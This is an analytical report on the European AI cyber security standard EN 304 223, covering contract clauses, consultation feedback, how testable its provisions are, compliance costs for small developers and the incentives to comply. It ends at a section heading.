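A customer who wants a supplier to follow EN 304 223 has to name the standard, say which roles and provisions apply, say what evidence it will accept, and set out what happens if the supplier fails. Suppose an insurer buys a system that reads claims documents and runs it on its own servers. A weak clause might be:

> The Supplier shall follow industry best practice and relevant international standards on AI security.

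The supplier could say it meets the "best practice" requirement because it has an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate or has read the OWASP list. The insurer would have no agreed way to check, and if something went wrong, it would have to argue about what "best practice" meant.

Changing the clause to "shall comply with EN 304 223" would help less than one might expect. Several of the provisions that would be most useful to a customer are only recommendations, as the wording that ETSI chose for each one makes clear:

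| What the insurer wants | Provision | Status in the standard |
|---|---|---|
| A security test before release | 5.2.5-1 | Required |
| The findings of that test | 5.2.5-3 | Recommended |
| Documents on the system's design and maintenance | 5.2.4-1 | Writing them is required, sharing them is recommended |
| Help during and after an attack | 5.3.1-3 | Recommended, with the process agreed in contracts |
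| Security updates | 5.4.1-1 | Required "where possible" |

A usable clause turns these recommendations into duties. This one is an illustration, and a lawyer would add to it:

> (1) The Supplier is the Developer of the System and the Customer is its System Operator, as ETSI EN 304 223 V2.1.1 defines those terms. The Supplier shall meet every "shall" provision of that standard that applies to Developers. (2) The Supplier shall also share its security test findings (5.2.5-3) and system documentation (5.2.4-1) with the Customer, and help the Customer contain any attack on the System (5.3.1-3). (3) Before delivery and once a year afterwards, the Supplier shall provide a signed statement of how it meets each provision, with supporting documents, and a report from an independent tester the Customer has approved. (4) The Supplier shall report any failure to meet these terms within five working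 days and correct it within 30. If it does not, the Customer may end the contract and recover fees paid for the remaining period.

The roles depend on who runs the system. If the supplier hosted it as a service, the supplier would be both Developer and System Operator. Under Provision 5.2.5-3, developers are to share test findings with system operators, so the supplier could comply without sharing them with the customer. The second paragraph therefore names the customer.

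The customer approves the tester because a vendor that chooses its own evaluator has a reason to look for the most lenient one, a problem Anderson describes in government schemes for evaluating security products. Under the American "Orange Book" scheme, the government evaluated products that it would itself rely on. Later schemes, including the international Common Criteria, had the vendor choose and pay the evaluator. Anderson had been involved in about half a dozen disputes over Common Criteria evaluations and found the approach unsatisfactory in all of them.

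The signed statement substitutes for a certificate. If the supplier can get an assessment under TS 104 216, ETSI's planned method, the insurer could accept that instead. The request need not be very long, since a questionnaire with one question for each of the 49 mandatory provisions would have fewer questions than any the Danish suppliers described.

### The model clauses that exist

Few customers will write such a clause from scratch, so ready-made ones could help considerably. Two governmental sets appeared in March 2025. One, the European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses*, has a full version for high-risk AI, a lighter one for other AI, and a commentary on how to use them. *EU's Community of Practice Publishes Updated AI Model Contractual Clauses*, an article on the legal blog Inside Privacy, describes the clauses as non-binding templates for public bodies that buy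 AI from outside suppliers, and adds that there is still no standard approach to AI contracts.

The EU clauses leave buyers to specify most of the security requirements themselves. Article 8 of the high-risk version covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but leaves all the substantive requirements to two annexes. *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, a critical review, reports that one annex is blank and the other almost blank, and calls the article "an empty shell". Buyers who already know what to ask for can fill in the annexes, perhaps with the provisions above, but the clauses give little help to those who don't.

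The other set comes from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency. *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells, describes it as written for government buyers but also relevant to private ones. Both sets came out about nine months before EN 304 223, so those versions could not have named it.

### Small customers and large model providers

A security clause only helps if the supplier agrees to it. An insurer can probably get most of the terms it wants from a small developer, but a dental practice with a ChatGPT subscription cannot. In IFF's survey, 38% of firms using AI named ChatGPT, more than any other product. DSIT also reports that 63% of firms that had outsourced the development of their AI had specific security practices for it, compared with 31% of those that had bought it off the shelf. Only 35 firms had outsourced, and they may have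 been more careful to begin with, but commissioning a system at least involves a negotiation in which security can come up.

Small customers have little leverage even over small suppliers. Asadi and colleagues report that one of the Danish firms, with 10 to 49 staff, had a small client that asked for a certificate because its own clients wanted one. The firm refused to get one unless the client paid for it, because the client's business alone did not justify the cost. A large model provider has even less to lose by turning down one small customer, but the study did not cover how such providers respond.

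The same case shows how a request can fail as it passes along a supply chain. The small client's own customers made the demand, but the supplier had no reason to meet it. Something similar could happen when a bank asks for compliance with EN 304 223 from a small software company whose product is built on a large provider's model. The software company can document and test its own work, but it may be unable to get the provider to do anything extra.

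Small customers may still benefit from what large ones demand. Another Danish supplier invested early in meeting the requirements of its strictest clients, and found that "everybody else is just happy that you do". If a model provider tests its model more thoroughly because a bank insists, a dental practice that uses the same model also benefits. But the practice has no right to see the test report or to get help after an attack unless its own contract says so.

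## Are the standards clear and useful enough to follow?

A developer that knows EN 304 223 well may still decide not to follow it because the text seems too vague to act on, or too similar to standards the firm already uses. The firm may also doubt that complying would make its systems harder to attack. The fullest record of such complaints comes from DSIT's 2024 consultation on the draft UK AI code.

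DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) covers 123 responses, 68% of them from organisations. Of the 72 organisations that said where they were headquartered, 54% were in the UK and 26% in North America. Anyone could respond, and a trade body answering for all its members counted as one response, just as a single academic did.

Of the 116 people who answered the question, 80% supported the plan for a voluntary code followed by a global standard. Another 11% opposed it, mainly because some thought a new standard was unnecessary and others wanted the government to make the requirements mandatory immediately.

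### Too little detail, or too much

Respondents were less satisfied with the text than with the plan. When DSIT asked whether the draft gave enough detail to improve the security of AI systems, 45% of 107 respondents said yes, 32% said no and 23% did not know. DSIT calls the 45% "a majority", which is true only if those who did not know are excluded, raising the share to 58%.

All 48 respondents who answered yes still added a comment, and their most common request was for more detail, such as sub-provisions and guidance. Other comments suggest that parts of the draft were also unclear. Some respondents misread the purpose of the principle on human responsibility, and several interpreted a provision on communicating with end-users in different ways. DSIT rewrote both the principle and the provision.

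Some respondents, though, wanted less detail in particular provisions. The draft had four provisions on red teaming, in which testers attack a system as a real adversary would. Some respondents found these too prescriptive because no international framework for red teaming exists, and DSIT cut them to two. DSIT also removed specific time periods, so the standard requires organisations to review their AI security training "regularly" without specifying how often.

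DSIT responded to the general request for detail with the implementation guide. It refused to put finer sub-provisions in the code itself because it did not want the code to be prescriptive and thought respondents had supported the existing level of detail. It did add a few while revising, including one on encouraging staff to report security risks. ETSI's version of the guide works through examples such as a hospital chatbot and a law firm that combines an openly available model with confidential casework (ETSI, *A world first*, 2026).

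Putting the detail in a separate guide makes sense, since ETSI can revise a guide more easily than a European Standard, which national standards bodies have to approve. But the guide is optional, so a supplier can ignore its 48-hour deadline for fixing critical flaws and still comply with the standard. The detail is therefore more useful to a developer that wants to know what to do than to a customer that wants to make the developer do it.

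The 32% were judging a draft that had no guide, and DSIT has since revised it. Presumably fewer of them would object to the current text.

### One more document among many

techUK (2024) reported that most of the members who contributed to its consultation response thought firms did not need a new code at all. They wanted the government to encourage firms to apply existing standards to AI before working out where AI needed something extra. techUK also said that using the AI code together with the planned code for software vendors would take "significant effort". A company that sells software with a model inside it would have to use both.

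This approach makes sense for a firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate. Such a firm already controls access to its systems and plans for incidents, so a short list of additions for AI would save it from reading the rest. But many small developers have no such certificate and need the basics too. Existing standards also offered little guidance on poisoning or prompt injection in 2024. ISO/IEC 27090, which covers both, came out only this October.

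DSIT replied that it would keep working with other standards bodies but preferred ETSI because industry has a key role there, the standards are free and the process is usually fast. This explains why DSIT chose ETSI over another body, but not why anyone should write a new document, which techUK's members had questioned. DSIT also cited the 80% support for its plan, but that figure counts techUK's response as one of 116, although techUK was speaking for its members.

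Some respondents were also confused by the number of government codes. DSIT calls this a "less commonly cited" theme, meaning that fewer than 15% of respondents mentioned it. Only 32 people explained their answers, so if DSIT applied the threshold to them, at most four raised the point. A few people answering the final question said it was unclear how the code fitted with other government publications. DSIT intends the codes to work as modules, with general advice for every organisation and more specific codes for particular technologies, and it promised to explain this better.

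The overlap has grown since then. The UK AI code still exists alongside a European Standard, EN 304 223, with nearly the same wording. In January 2026, a notice on Wired-Gov, a government news site, said the UK would "soon" update the code to match the standard, and in July DSIT was still promising to do so "shortly". A second European standard is on the way. BSI's draft of it, *BS EN 18282 Artificial intelligence — Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is dated 7 May 2026. A developer that expects to need EN 18282 might reasonably wait for it before working through the 72 provisions of EN 304 223.

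ETSI's standard points developers to related documents at the start of most principles, with 12 references for Principle 2 alone. But it cites each document as a whole, so a developer that already follows OWASP's advice cannot tell from these references which provisions it has covered and which remain. A mapping would show this by matching the requirements of one document to those of another. By May 2026, ETSI had mapped the standard to the EU AI Act, NIST's AI cyber profile and Singapore's AI security guidelines. These mappings should reduce the work for firms that already use one of those documents, and they are a better answer to techUK's members than the one DSIT gave in 2025.

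### How security firms explain their ratings

Security providers expect the codes and the standard to have a moderate influence on their services. AI security providers gave an average score of 6.1 out of 10, and software security providers gave the code that applies to them 6.0. The most common score was 5 among AI security providers and 8 among software security providers. DSIT reports both groups' reasons together, so some of the criticisms below may come only from software security providers.

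Most respondents chose a score from 4 to 7. They typically found the documents helpful but did not expect them to change much. Some were unsure whether the codes did more than summarise existing guidance, and others said the language was too high-level to show what a firm had to do. A few, particularly in AI, thought standards were changing so fast that customers' needs and technical realities would matter more.

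Some of those who gave a score of 1 to 3 already followed other frameworks, such as OWASP's. Others had clients abroad and expected international standards to take precedence. Some mentioned a lack of customer demand, and a few AI security providers admitted they did not know or understand the code well. One respondent said that businesses "have their own ways of working". That may be common, since 54% of AI security providers said they refer to their own internal processes when creating or selling services.

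The point about foreign clients applies more to the UK AI code than to EN 304 223, which DSIT took to ETSI partly to solve this problem. Still, a US client that asks for NIST's framework may not accept a European Standard instead, even if their contents are similar.

Firms' opinions of the documents' quality are hard to infer from the scores. Many firms that gave high scores said the code matched what they already did, and some that gave low scores said they already followed something else, so two firms with identical practices could answer 9 and 2. Pye Tait also showed respondents only brief summaries of the principles, without the provisions under them, so some complaints about high-level language may be about the summaries. But a developer with no security specialist might find the same text much harder to use.

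### What makes a provision testable

When the standard was out for approval, Hall wrote that it would contain "clear, testable requirements". ETSI (2025) had already described the 72 provisions of the earlier specification as "trackable", which is true of some of them.

A provision is testable if two competent assessors, working separately on the same system, would reach the same verdict. They need to know what to examine, how to examine it and what counts as a pass. Provision 5.2.4-1.2 comes close, requiring developers to release cryptographic hashes (checksums that change if anyone alters the file) for any model components they make available to others. The assessor downloads a component, computes its hash and checks that it matches the published one.

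Provision 5.1.2-2 is much harder to test. It requires developers and system operators to ensure that AI systems are designed and implemented to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it does not specify which attacks, how many attempts an assessor should make or how many may succeed. The number of attempts alone can decide the result. Suppose that hidden instructions in a document take control of an AI system 2% of the time, and that each attempt is independent. An assessor who tries 10 documents has an 82% chance (0.98 to the power of 10) of seeing no attack succeed, while one who tries 200 has about a 2% chance. The two assessors would probably reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and both could defend their verdicts from the text.

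Many provisions fall between these two, as some examples from ETSI show:

| Requirement | What an assessor can check | What the assessor has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Release hashes for model components (5.2.4-1.2) | Whether the hashes match the files | Very little |
| Publish a vulnerability disclosure policy (5.2.2-4) | Whether the policy is online | Whether it is "clear and accessible" |
| Include AI security in staff training and review it regularly (5.1.1-1) | The course material and the dates of changes | How often is "regularly" |
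| Protect confidential training data and model weights (5.2.1-4.2) | Which protections exist | Whether they are "proportionate" |
| Withstand adversarial attacks (5.1.2-2) | The results of attacks on the system | Which attacks to try, and how many may succeed |

The provisions that are easiest to test may reveal the least about security. For example, a matching hash shows that nobody has altered the file since the developer computed the hash, but the hash would still match if an attacker had poisoned the training data before that.

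ETSI could make the last provision testable by adding a pass mark, for example that a system may follow the instructions in no more than one in 1,000 malicious documents from a named collection. But developers could then train their systems to resist those documents, and attackers would write different ones. The collection would also need constant updating. For a similar reason, DSIT moved one training provision from the draft code into the guide, so that the code would stay relevant as technology changed. Vague wording stays relevant for longer, but someone has to decide what it means in each case.

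### Waiting for a test method

TS 104 216, ETSI's planned assessment method, should settle such questions. It was still in development in January 2026, and ETSI did not mention it in May when describing the standard and the supporting documents. In early December 2026 there was no sign of a published version, or of any organisation certifying firms against EN 304 223.

ETSI has already published assessment instructions for its security standard for internet-connected consumer devices, in a companion document called TS 103 701. The Future of Privacy Forum's *ETSI’s consumer IoT cybersecurity ‘conformance assessments’* cites Germany's federal information security office as saying that the companion makes test results comparable. But the device standard targets elementary weaknesses, such as easily guessable passwords, that an assessor can check for directly. The requirement to "withstand adversarial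 AI attacks" will be harder to turn into a test procedure.

Until there is a method for assessing compliance, a developer can assess itself or pay a consultant whose verdict another consultant might dispute. This removes much of the commercial reward for complying. DSIT argued in 2025 that the code would let some AI suppliers "positively differentiate themselves", but a careless supplier can claim to meet all 49 mandatory provisions just as easily as a careful one. Some consultation respondents asked for a certification scheme to set compliant suppliers apart, and DSIT answered that it was talking to the certification industry.

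### Does compliance make a system more secure?

A certificate would be of little use if firms could comply and remain easy to attack. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) argues that this can happen under three other AI frameworks: NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the AI and Data Protection Risk Toolkit from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), and ALTAI, an EU checklist for trustworthy AI. The paper does not cover EN 304 223, the UK AI code or ISO/IEC 42001.

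Five researchers read the three documents line by line between May 2023 and May 2024. They recorded a "security concern" wherever a recommendation, if followed as written, could weaken security or expose sensitive data. They rated each concern for probability (1 to 5) and severity (1 to 4), and multiplied the ratings to get a risk score. Agreement between the researchers was high, at 0.84 to 0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Four outside experts reviewed a selection of the concerns, mainly the more serious ones, and a concern was kept if at least three of the experts accepted it.

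The researchers found 136 concerns: 78 in NIST's framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. Their main measure is the "compliance-security gap", which they describe as the share of high-risk concerns that remain unaddressed. The gap is 69% for NIST, 75% for ALTAI and 80% for the ICO toolkit.

That description does not match their own formula, which divides the number of concerns rated high or extremely high by the total number of concerns. An 80% gap means that the researchers rated 80% of the problems they found as serious, not that a firm following the toolkit would leave 80% of its risks unaddressed. A framework with four serious problems out of five would score the same as one with 400 out of 500.

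The percentages also disagree with the counts in the same paper:

| Framework | Concerns | Rated high or extremely high | Share | Reported gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 78 | 49 | 63% | 69% |
| ALTAI | 28 | 17 | 61% | 75% |
| ICO toolkit | 30 | 19 | 63% | 80% |

On these counts, the three frameworks are nearly equal. The difference may arise because the researchers classified concerns in two ways, once with a risk matrix and once with the scores. But their discussion gives a third figure for NIST, 56%, and one of their tables swaps the totals for NIST and ALTAI, so it would be unwise to rely on any of the percentages.

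The researchers attributed 60 of the 136 concerns to processes that a framework did not define well enough, and another 33 to ambiguous wording. For example, they objected to "appropriate" technical measures and "easily accessible" information in the ICO toolkit, and to "regular tracking" in NIST's framework. The wording of EN 304 223 is very similar. Under it, organisations are to identify "appropriate measures" to secure their models, inform users "in an accessible way" and keep training "regularly reviewed". The same researchers would probably have objected to all three phrases, including the one that DSIT deliberately made vaguer.

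But EN 304 223 should cover security better than these frameworks, because ETSI wrote it specifically to deal with attacks on AI. The ICO wrote its toolkit to protect personal data, and ALTAI is about trustworthy AI in general, so gaps in their coverage of security are unsurprising. The researchers acknowledge this, and direct their criticism at organisations that use such documents as security guides.

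*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* also audits the text of the frameworks, and vague text does not always lead to weak security, because a capable developer may read "appropriate measures" and choose good ones. The researchers illustrate their concerns with real incidents, but several happened before the frameworks existed. For example, they use the 2015 breach at the health insurer Anthem to illustrate a gap in NIST's framework, but NIST published that framework in 2023, so the breach cannot have resulted from following it.

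A proper test of this criticism would compare how often attacks succeed against developers that comply with the standard and against similar developers that do not. Nobody can do this for EN 304 223 yet, because without an agreed assessment, nobody can reliably tell which developers comply.

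## What does compliance cost a small firm?

Almost all of the cost of complying with EN 304 223 is staff time and outside help. The document is free, and the nearly identical technical specification from ETSI is only 15 pages long. The UK surveys did not ask developers what they spend on compliance, so the best way to get a figure for a small firm is to estimate the work each provision requires.

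### Which costs grow with the firm

The firm first has to read the standard and decide which provisions apply. For each AI system, it then needs a threat model (a list of the ways someone could attack the system and the firm's response to each), an inventory of models and datasets, and documentation. It also has to train its staff and test each system before release. The standard does not require the firm to pay outsiders for testing or assessment, though a customer might.

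Upkeep is hard to predict because the firm has to do several things "regularly". Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* interprets this as anything from continuous checks for high-risk systems to annual checks for low-risk ones. A half-day review would take 26 days a year if done weekly, but only half a day if done annually.

Most of these costs depend very little on the number of employees. A threat model for a contract-drafting system covers the same attacks whether 12 people or 1,200 work for the company that built it. An inventory or a public policy on reporting vulnerabilities also takes about the same work at either size. Training is the main exception, since every new employee needs some. Costs also rise with the number of AI systems, but a firm with 100 times the staff is unlikely to have 100 times as many systems.

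### A small firm that builds a legal language model

Sotiropoulos illustrates the UK AI code with several invented organisations. One is a small organisation that develops a language model for legal work and contract negotiation, releases it openly and earns money from support agreements. He doesn't give its exact size or estimate its costs. Suppose it has 12 staff, six of them developers, and builds its product by training an existing open model further. Suppose also that it already uses version control and backups but has no AI security documents.

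This firm is a developer, and the customers who run its model are system operators. Eight of the 49 mandatory provisions apply only to system operators. Another applies only to developers that offer an API, which lets customers' software send queries to a model the developer hosts. The firm publishes its model instead, so that provision does not apply either, which leaves 40.

The staff days below are illustrative guesses, not measurements. The provision numbers are those of the UK AI code.

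| Work | Provisions | What the firm does | Days, first year | Days, each later year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the standard | None | Decides what applies | 4 | 1 |
| Training | 1.1, 1.1.1, 1.2, 1.2.2 | Studies free material, reviews code together | 14 | 7 |
| Design and threat modelling | 2.1, 2.1.1, 2.2, 2.5, 2.6, 3.1, 3.1.1, 3.1.2, 3.2, 4.3 | Assesses risks, fills in threat model templates | 15 | 5 |
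| Inventory and audit trail | 2.3, 5.1, 5.2 | Registers models, datasets and their versions | 8 | 4 |
| Data and infrastructure | 5.4, 5.4.1, 5.4.2, 6.1, 6.3 | Encrypts data, limits access, separates environments | 15 | 5 |
| Incidents and updates | 6.4, 6.5, 11.1, 11.1.1 | Publishes a contact address, tests a recovery plan, issues patches | 8 | 8 |
| Supply chain | 2.4, 2.7, 7.1, 7.2.1, 7.3 | Scans outside models, asks suppliers for evidence | 10 | 5 |
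| Documentation | 8.1, 8.1.2, 8.2, 10.1, 10.2 | Records design and data sources, releases hashes, informs operators | 10 | 4 |
| Security testing | 9.1, 9.2 | Attacks its own model, helps customers test | 15 | 10 |
| Disposal | 13.1, 13.2 | Deletes old data and models securely | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 40 provisions | | 100 | 50 |

If a staff day costs £400 including overheads (also an illustrative figure), the firm spends £40,000 in the first year and £20,000 in each later year. The first year's 100 days are nearly half of one person's working year, or about 4% of the working time of all 12 staff. If the true figures were all half or all double the estimates in the table, the first-year cost would be £20,000 or £80,000. It would probably be nearer £20,000 for a firm with an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, and nearer £80,000 for one that trained its model on data from thousands of websites.

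These totals assume that the firm takes the simpler options that Sotiropoulos allows a small organisation. For example, he accepts a wiki page describing how the team assesses risks in place of a formal risk management framework. For secure coding training, he suggests code reviews and mentoring.

He is less lenient elsewhere, and expects the firm to have the same kind of asset inventory and access controls as the mid-size company that detects fraudulent payments. His advice on threat modelling is inconsistent. Under one provision he recommends a "lightweight approach", but under another he expects the same type of modelling as from a company that sells access to a model handling text, audio and images. A 12-person firm that followed the second piece of advice would need far more than 15 days.

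Testing could also cost more than the table shows. Sotiropoulos proposes that the firm test the model by attacking it, with help from volunteers in the open-source community. Skilled volunteers might be willing to test a well-known model but not a niche one for contract negotiation, in which case the firm would have to choose between weaker testing and paying for experts.

### The cost per employee

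Staff spend 12 of the first year's 100 days in training. Each of the 12 employees trains for half a day, and the six developers each train for an additional full day, for an average of one day per employee. The other 88 days do not depend on the number of employees, as long as the firm has only one model.

| | 12 staff, one model | 1,200 staff, one model | 1,200 staff, ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
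| Fixed days | 88 | 88 | 880 |
| Days spent in training | 12 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
| Total days | 100 | 1,288 | 2,080 |
| Days per employee | 8.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| Cost per employee | £3,333 | £429 | £693 |

Even with ten models, the large firm spends about a fifth as many staff days per employee as the small one. The ten-model column assumes that the large firm saves no time by reusing work from one model to the next, which is pessimistic. Large firms do have more layers of approval, and Sotiropoulos expects more of large firms, such as formal reviews of threat models before each major release. But the large firm would have to spend 10,000 staff days, or a year's full-time work for about 45 people, to match the small firm's staff days per employee.

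### What AI security firms charge

A firm that lacks the time or skills can buy help. Pye Tait surveyed AI security providers and asked for the average annual cost, per client, of each of their most popular services. According to DSIT, 48 providers answered for 236 services. Of these services, 35% were free to the client and 37% cost £50,000 or more a year.

Ordinary software security was generally cheaper. Of 875 services, 39% cost less than £5,000 a year and only 7% cost £50,000 or more.

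DSIT concludes that cost is "less likely to be a significant barrier" for smaller organisations developing AI or software, because providers price flexibly and charge a wide range of amounts. The figures don't support this conclusion for AI security, though it is plausible for software security.

The percentages count services, not clients, and DSIT does not split them by client size, so the free services might go mostly to large customers as extras on bigger contracts. DSIT also doesn't explain why so many services are free. Some may be trials, since a few providers said their services were still at the proof-of-concept stage, and others may be add-ons to something the client already pays for. If the free services are mainly advice and the expensive ones mainly penetration tests, a small firm that needs a test gains little from the free 35%.

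A single £50,000 service would cost the 12-person firm more than all the staff time spent on compliance in the first year. The service would cost £4,167 per employee, compared with £42 in a firm of 1,200.

That comparison probably overstates what a small firm would pay. Providers told Pye Tait that prices generally rise with the size of the client and the complexity of the work, and the large providers in the survey may mostly serve large clients. A 12-person developer might get a quote well below £50,000, but the survey data can't confirm this, so DSIT should have treated the cost to small firms as unknown. Prices for outside services also exclude the time a developer's own staff spend on compliance.

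DSIT also reports that no AI security provider cited financial cost or time as a barrier. Pye Tait had asked these firms why they did not offer certain services, such as model disposal, to their clients. Their reasons have little to do with what a developer would pay to meet the standard, so the finding is not good evidence that compliance is affordable.

### Where the €200,000 figure comes from

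*Making digital regulation work*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, gives a much higher figure for the EU AI Act. Citing a study by the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute, it puts the cost of complying with the Act through technical standards at about €200,000 a year or more for SMEs, and much more for large companies.

In that study, Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, draw on interviews with 23 European organisations, which had between five and 4,000 employees. They included the model developer Mistral and the defence company Helsing. The passage on costs has no average across the 23, only estimates from some of them:

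| Who gave the estimate | Estimate |
|---|---|
| AI providers, in a passage about the burden on startups with fewer than 20 staff | About €100,000 a year for compliance staff, plus 10–20% of management's time |
| A medical technology company | More than €200,000 for certification |
| Legal technology companies | €200,000–300,000 a year |

The lowest estimate is €100,000 plus some of management's time, which is probably less than €200,000 a year. The total would reach €200,000 only if management cost at least €500,000 a year, which would be a lot for a startup with fewer than 20 staff. The medical company's figure is for certification, which Kilian and colleagues do not describe as an annual cost.

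The interviewees were also estimating future costs. Most of the standards were still drafts when the study came out in March 2025, and companies told the researchers that they did not know what evidence of compliance they would need. Two of the researchers had interests of their own, since Kilian was on the board of the German AI Association and ran CertifAI, a company that tests AI systems, and Ebel worked at CertifAI too. The estimates may still be right, but they are a few companies' expectations and a weak basis for a figure about SMEs in general.

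Even if these estimates were accurate, they would not measure the cost of complying with EN 304 223. The interviewees were discussing the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in medical devices, education or critical infrastructure. Kilian and colleagues cite an assumption that only 10–20% of the EU's AI companies make such systems. About 35 standards were in preparation for these rules, covering ten subjects that include cybersecurity, data quality, human oversight and accuracy. The study does not list EN 304 223 among the cybersecurity documents, and it does not report how much of any company's estimate was for security.

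At €100,000 a year, a startup with fewer than 20 staff would pay more than €5,000 per employee. The study is more useful on how small firms react to such costs. Kilian and colleagues found that smaller companies tended to put off compliance in their early stages, while some later-stage startups had been preparing since mid-2023. These companies expected the law to apply to them, so small firms will presumably put off a voluntary standard even more readily.

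### Buying standards and certificates

Unlike ETSI, ISO sells most of its standards. *Making digital regulation work* lists buying standards among the burdens on small companies. However, Kilian and colleagues expected the standards for the Act to be free, and reported that companies worried about the indirect costs.

The documents themselves are probably a minor cost for most firms. If five ISO standards cost £200 each (again an illustrative figure), the 12-person firm would pay £1,000, the cost of two and a half staff days. With free standards, a small firm can also read several in full before it decides which to follow.

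Certificates cost more, but ISO sets no price for ISO/IEC 42001 certification, so a small firm has to ask certification companies for quotes. Besides paying the auditor, the firm has to implement the standard. Most of the companies that Kilian and colleagues interviewed thought that a single standard such as ISO/IEC 27001 typically takes 12 months to implement, even with outside help.

The fee can still deter a small firm, as it did one of the Danish software suppliers. A developer that follows EN 304 223 avoids this cost for now because there is no certificate to buy.

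### Finding people who can do the work

Money does not help much if nobody suitable is available. Testing a language model for prompt injection or data extraction takes different skills from testing a website, and a team of six developers may have nobody who has done it. Hiring one specialist would increase the whole firm's headcount by 8%, while a firm of 1,200 could hire ten and grow by less than 1%.

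Few firms sell these skills, and the services they offer also vary. By DSIT's count, the UK has 1,141 software security providers, and it has about a tenth as many AI security providers. The smaller AI security providers typically offer only one or two AI services, most often penetration testing, while larger ones offer more. DSIT also found that methods for securing AI development are less settled than those for ordinary software, and that many providers are still working out how to secure systems after deployment. A small developer might therefore find it easier to hire a firm for penetration testing than for help with monitoring its model or disposing of it.

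This does not prove a shortage. Providers may offer few services because few clients ask for them. However, 22% of software security providers said that training for their own staff would help, which suggests that a lack of skills limits some of them. The survey does not show how long a small AI developer would have to wait for an expert, or how much it would pay.

### What a small firm can leave to its providers

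Many small firms do not train a model. In one of the guide's examples, a small retailer builds a shopping chatbot that uses another company's model through an API. That company trains the model and protects its weights. According to Sotiropoulos, a chatbot developer can rely on the provider's published evaluations or run its own, and does not need to monitor the model's internal workings.

This saves the retailer little, because the only mandatory provision he marks as not applicable to the chatbot is releasing hashes for model components. The retailer also runs the chatbot for its customers, which makes it a system operator as well as a developer and adds the eight provisions that the legal model firm avoided. It may have to meet up to 48 of the 49, more than a firm that builds a model and gives it away.

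Most of them should take the retailer less time, though. For instance, the retailer backs up its prompts and settings, while the legal model firm has to keep secure copies of its model versions and training datasets.

Relying on a provider also creates some work. The standard requires due diligence, and Sotiropoulos suggests that a small organisation ask its cloud and model providers for evidence that they follow the code. If they have none, he advises it to read their documentation and record what it finds. In another of his examples, a chatbot developer changes model providers because the first refused to include contract terms on encryption and the use of customer data. Switching may be more realistic for a small firm than negotiating, but the firm then has to check that its safeguards still work with the new model.

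A large model provider could save its customers much of this effort by publishing one statement of how it meets each provision. Thousands of small developers could then refer to that statement instead of each working out the answers from the provider's terms and conditions.

### The help on offer, and whether it works

Most of the help available for the standard itself is guidance. Sotiropoulos's guide is free, and most of its suggestions for a small organisation use free material from OWASP, the NCSC and similar bodies. SecurityBrief UK reported that ETSI aimed its own version partly at SMEs.

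Besides offering guidance, the EU AI Act allows small firms to provide simplified technical documentation, and their conformity assessment fees are supposed to reflect their size. They also get priority access to regulatory sandboxes, where a firm can develop and test an AI system under a regulator's supervision before selling it. But these measures reduce the cost of complying with the Act. They don't help a firm that only wants to follow EN 304 223, because it doesn't have to pay an assessment fee or send documents to a regulator.

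*Making digital regulation work* recommends further relief, including fewer standards and "well-funded, targeted subsidy programmes". A subsidy would directly offset the fixed costs. In the example, a £20,000 grant would cover half of the legal model firm's first-year compliance cost, but about 4% of the cost to a 1,200-person firm with one model.

There is little evidence on how well any of this works. The UK surveys did not cover whether the implementation guide had saved developers time.

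Kilian and colleagues found that companies in regulated fields such as healthcare were generally better prepared for the Act, because they already knew how to work with such rules. This is indirect evidence that a good guide could help, since it can pass on some of that knowledge. However, startups and smaller SMEs in the same fields still struggled, because they had too few people to do the work. In the example, a guide might save the legal model firm most of the four days it spends reading the standard, and some of the 25 it spends on threat modelling and documentation. Its staff would still have to test the model, fix the problems they found and issue the patches.

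## Why would a developer follow a standard that nobody enforces?

A developer that knows roughly what compliance costs still has to decide whether to pay. If it cares only about money, it will comply when:

> cost of complying < profit from extra sales + developer's share of the losses avoided + expected penalty for not complying

The cost is what the developer spends in a year on staff time and outside help. Extra sales come from customers who would have gone elsewhere without evidence of compliance. The losses avoided are the reduction in the yearly chance of a serious breach, multiplied by the damage a breach does to everyone. The developer, however, counts only the share of that damage it would pay for itself. The expected penalty is the chance that a regulator, court or customer penalises the developer for not complying, multiplied by the size of the penalty. For a voluntary standard,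 the expected penalty is zero unless a customer's contract requires compliance.

Suppose complying costs £50,000 a year and cuts the yearly chance of a £5 million breach from 5% to 3%, and the developer would bear 20% of the damage (all figures are invented).

| | Everyone | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses avoided | £100,000 | £20,000 |
| Profit from extra sales | Not counted, since rivals may lose them | £10,000 |
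| Expected penalty avoided | Not counted | £0 |
| Total benefit | £100,000 | £30,000 |
| Cost | £50,000 | £50,000 |

The developer would lose £20,000 a year by complying, so it declines, although society would save £100,000 in expected losses for a cost of £50,000. Changing any one of these figures enough would reverse the decision:

| What changes | Now | The developer complies if it is |
|---|---|---|
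| Expected penalty | £0 | Above £20,000 |
| Developer's share of the loss | 20% | Above 40% |
| Profit from extra sales | £10,000 | Above £30,000 |

A £1 million fine would be enough to make the developer comply if it thought its yearly chance of paying the fine was above 2%. Several smaller changes together can also be enough. If the developer bears 30% of the loss, earns £15,000 from extra sales by complying and faces an expected penalty of £6,000 for not complying, the benefit of complying is £51,000 and the developer complies.

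The decision also depends on how far ahead the firm looks. The 12-person legal model firm from the cost estimate would spend £40,000 in the first year and £20,000 a year after that. If its benefits were also £30,000 a year, it would break even after two years and gain in the third. A start-up that doubts it will exist in three years would still decide against the standard.

The reduction in breach risk is the hardest figure to estimate. Nobody has measured it for EN 304 223, and a developer that thinks the standard is mostly paperwork will assume it is close to zero.

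### Who pays for a breach

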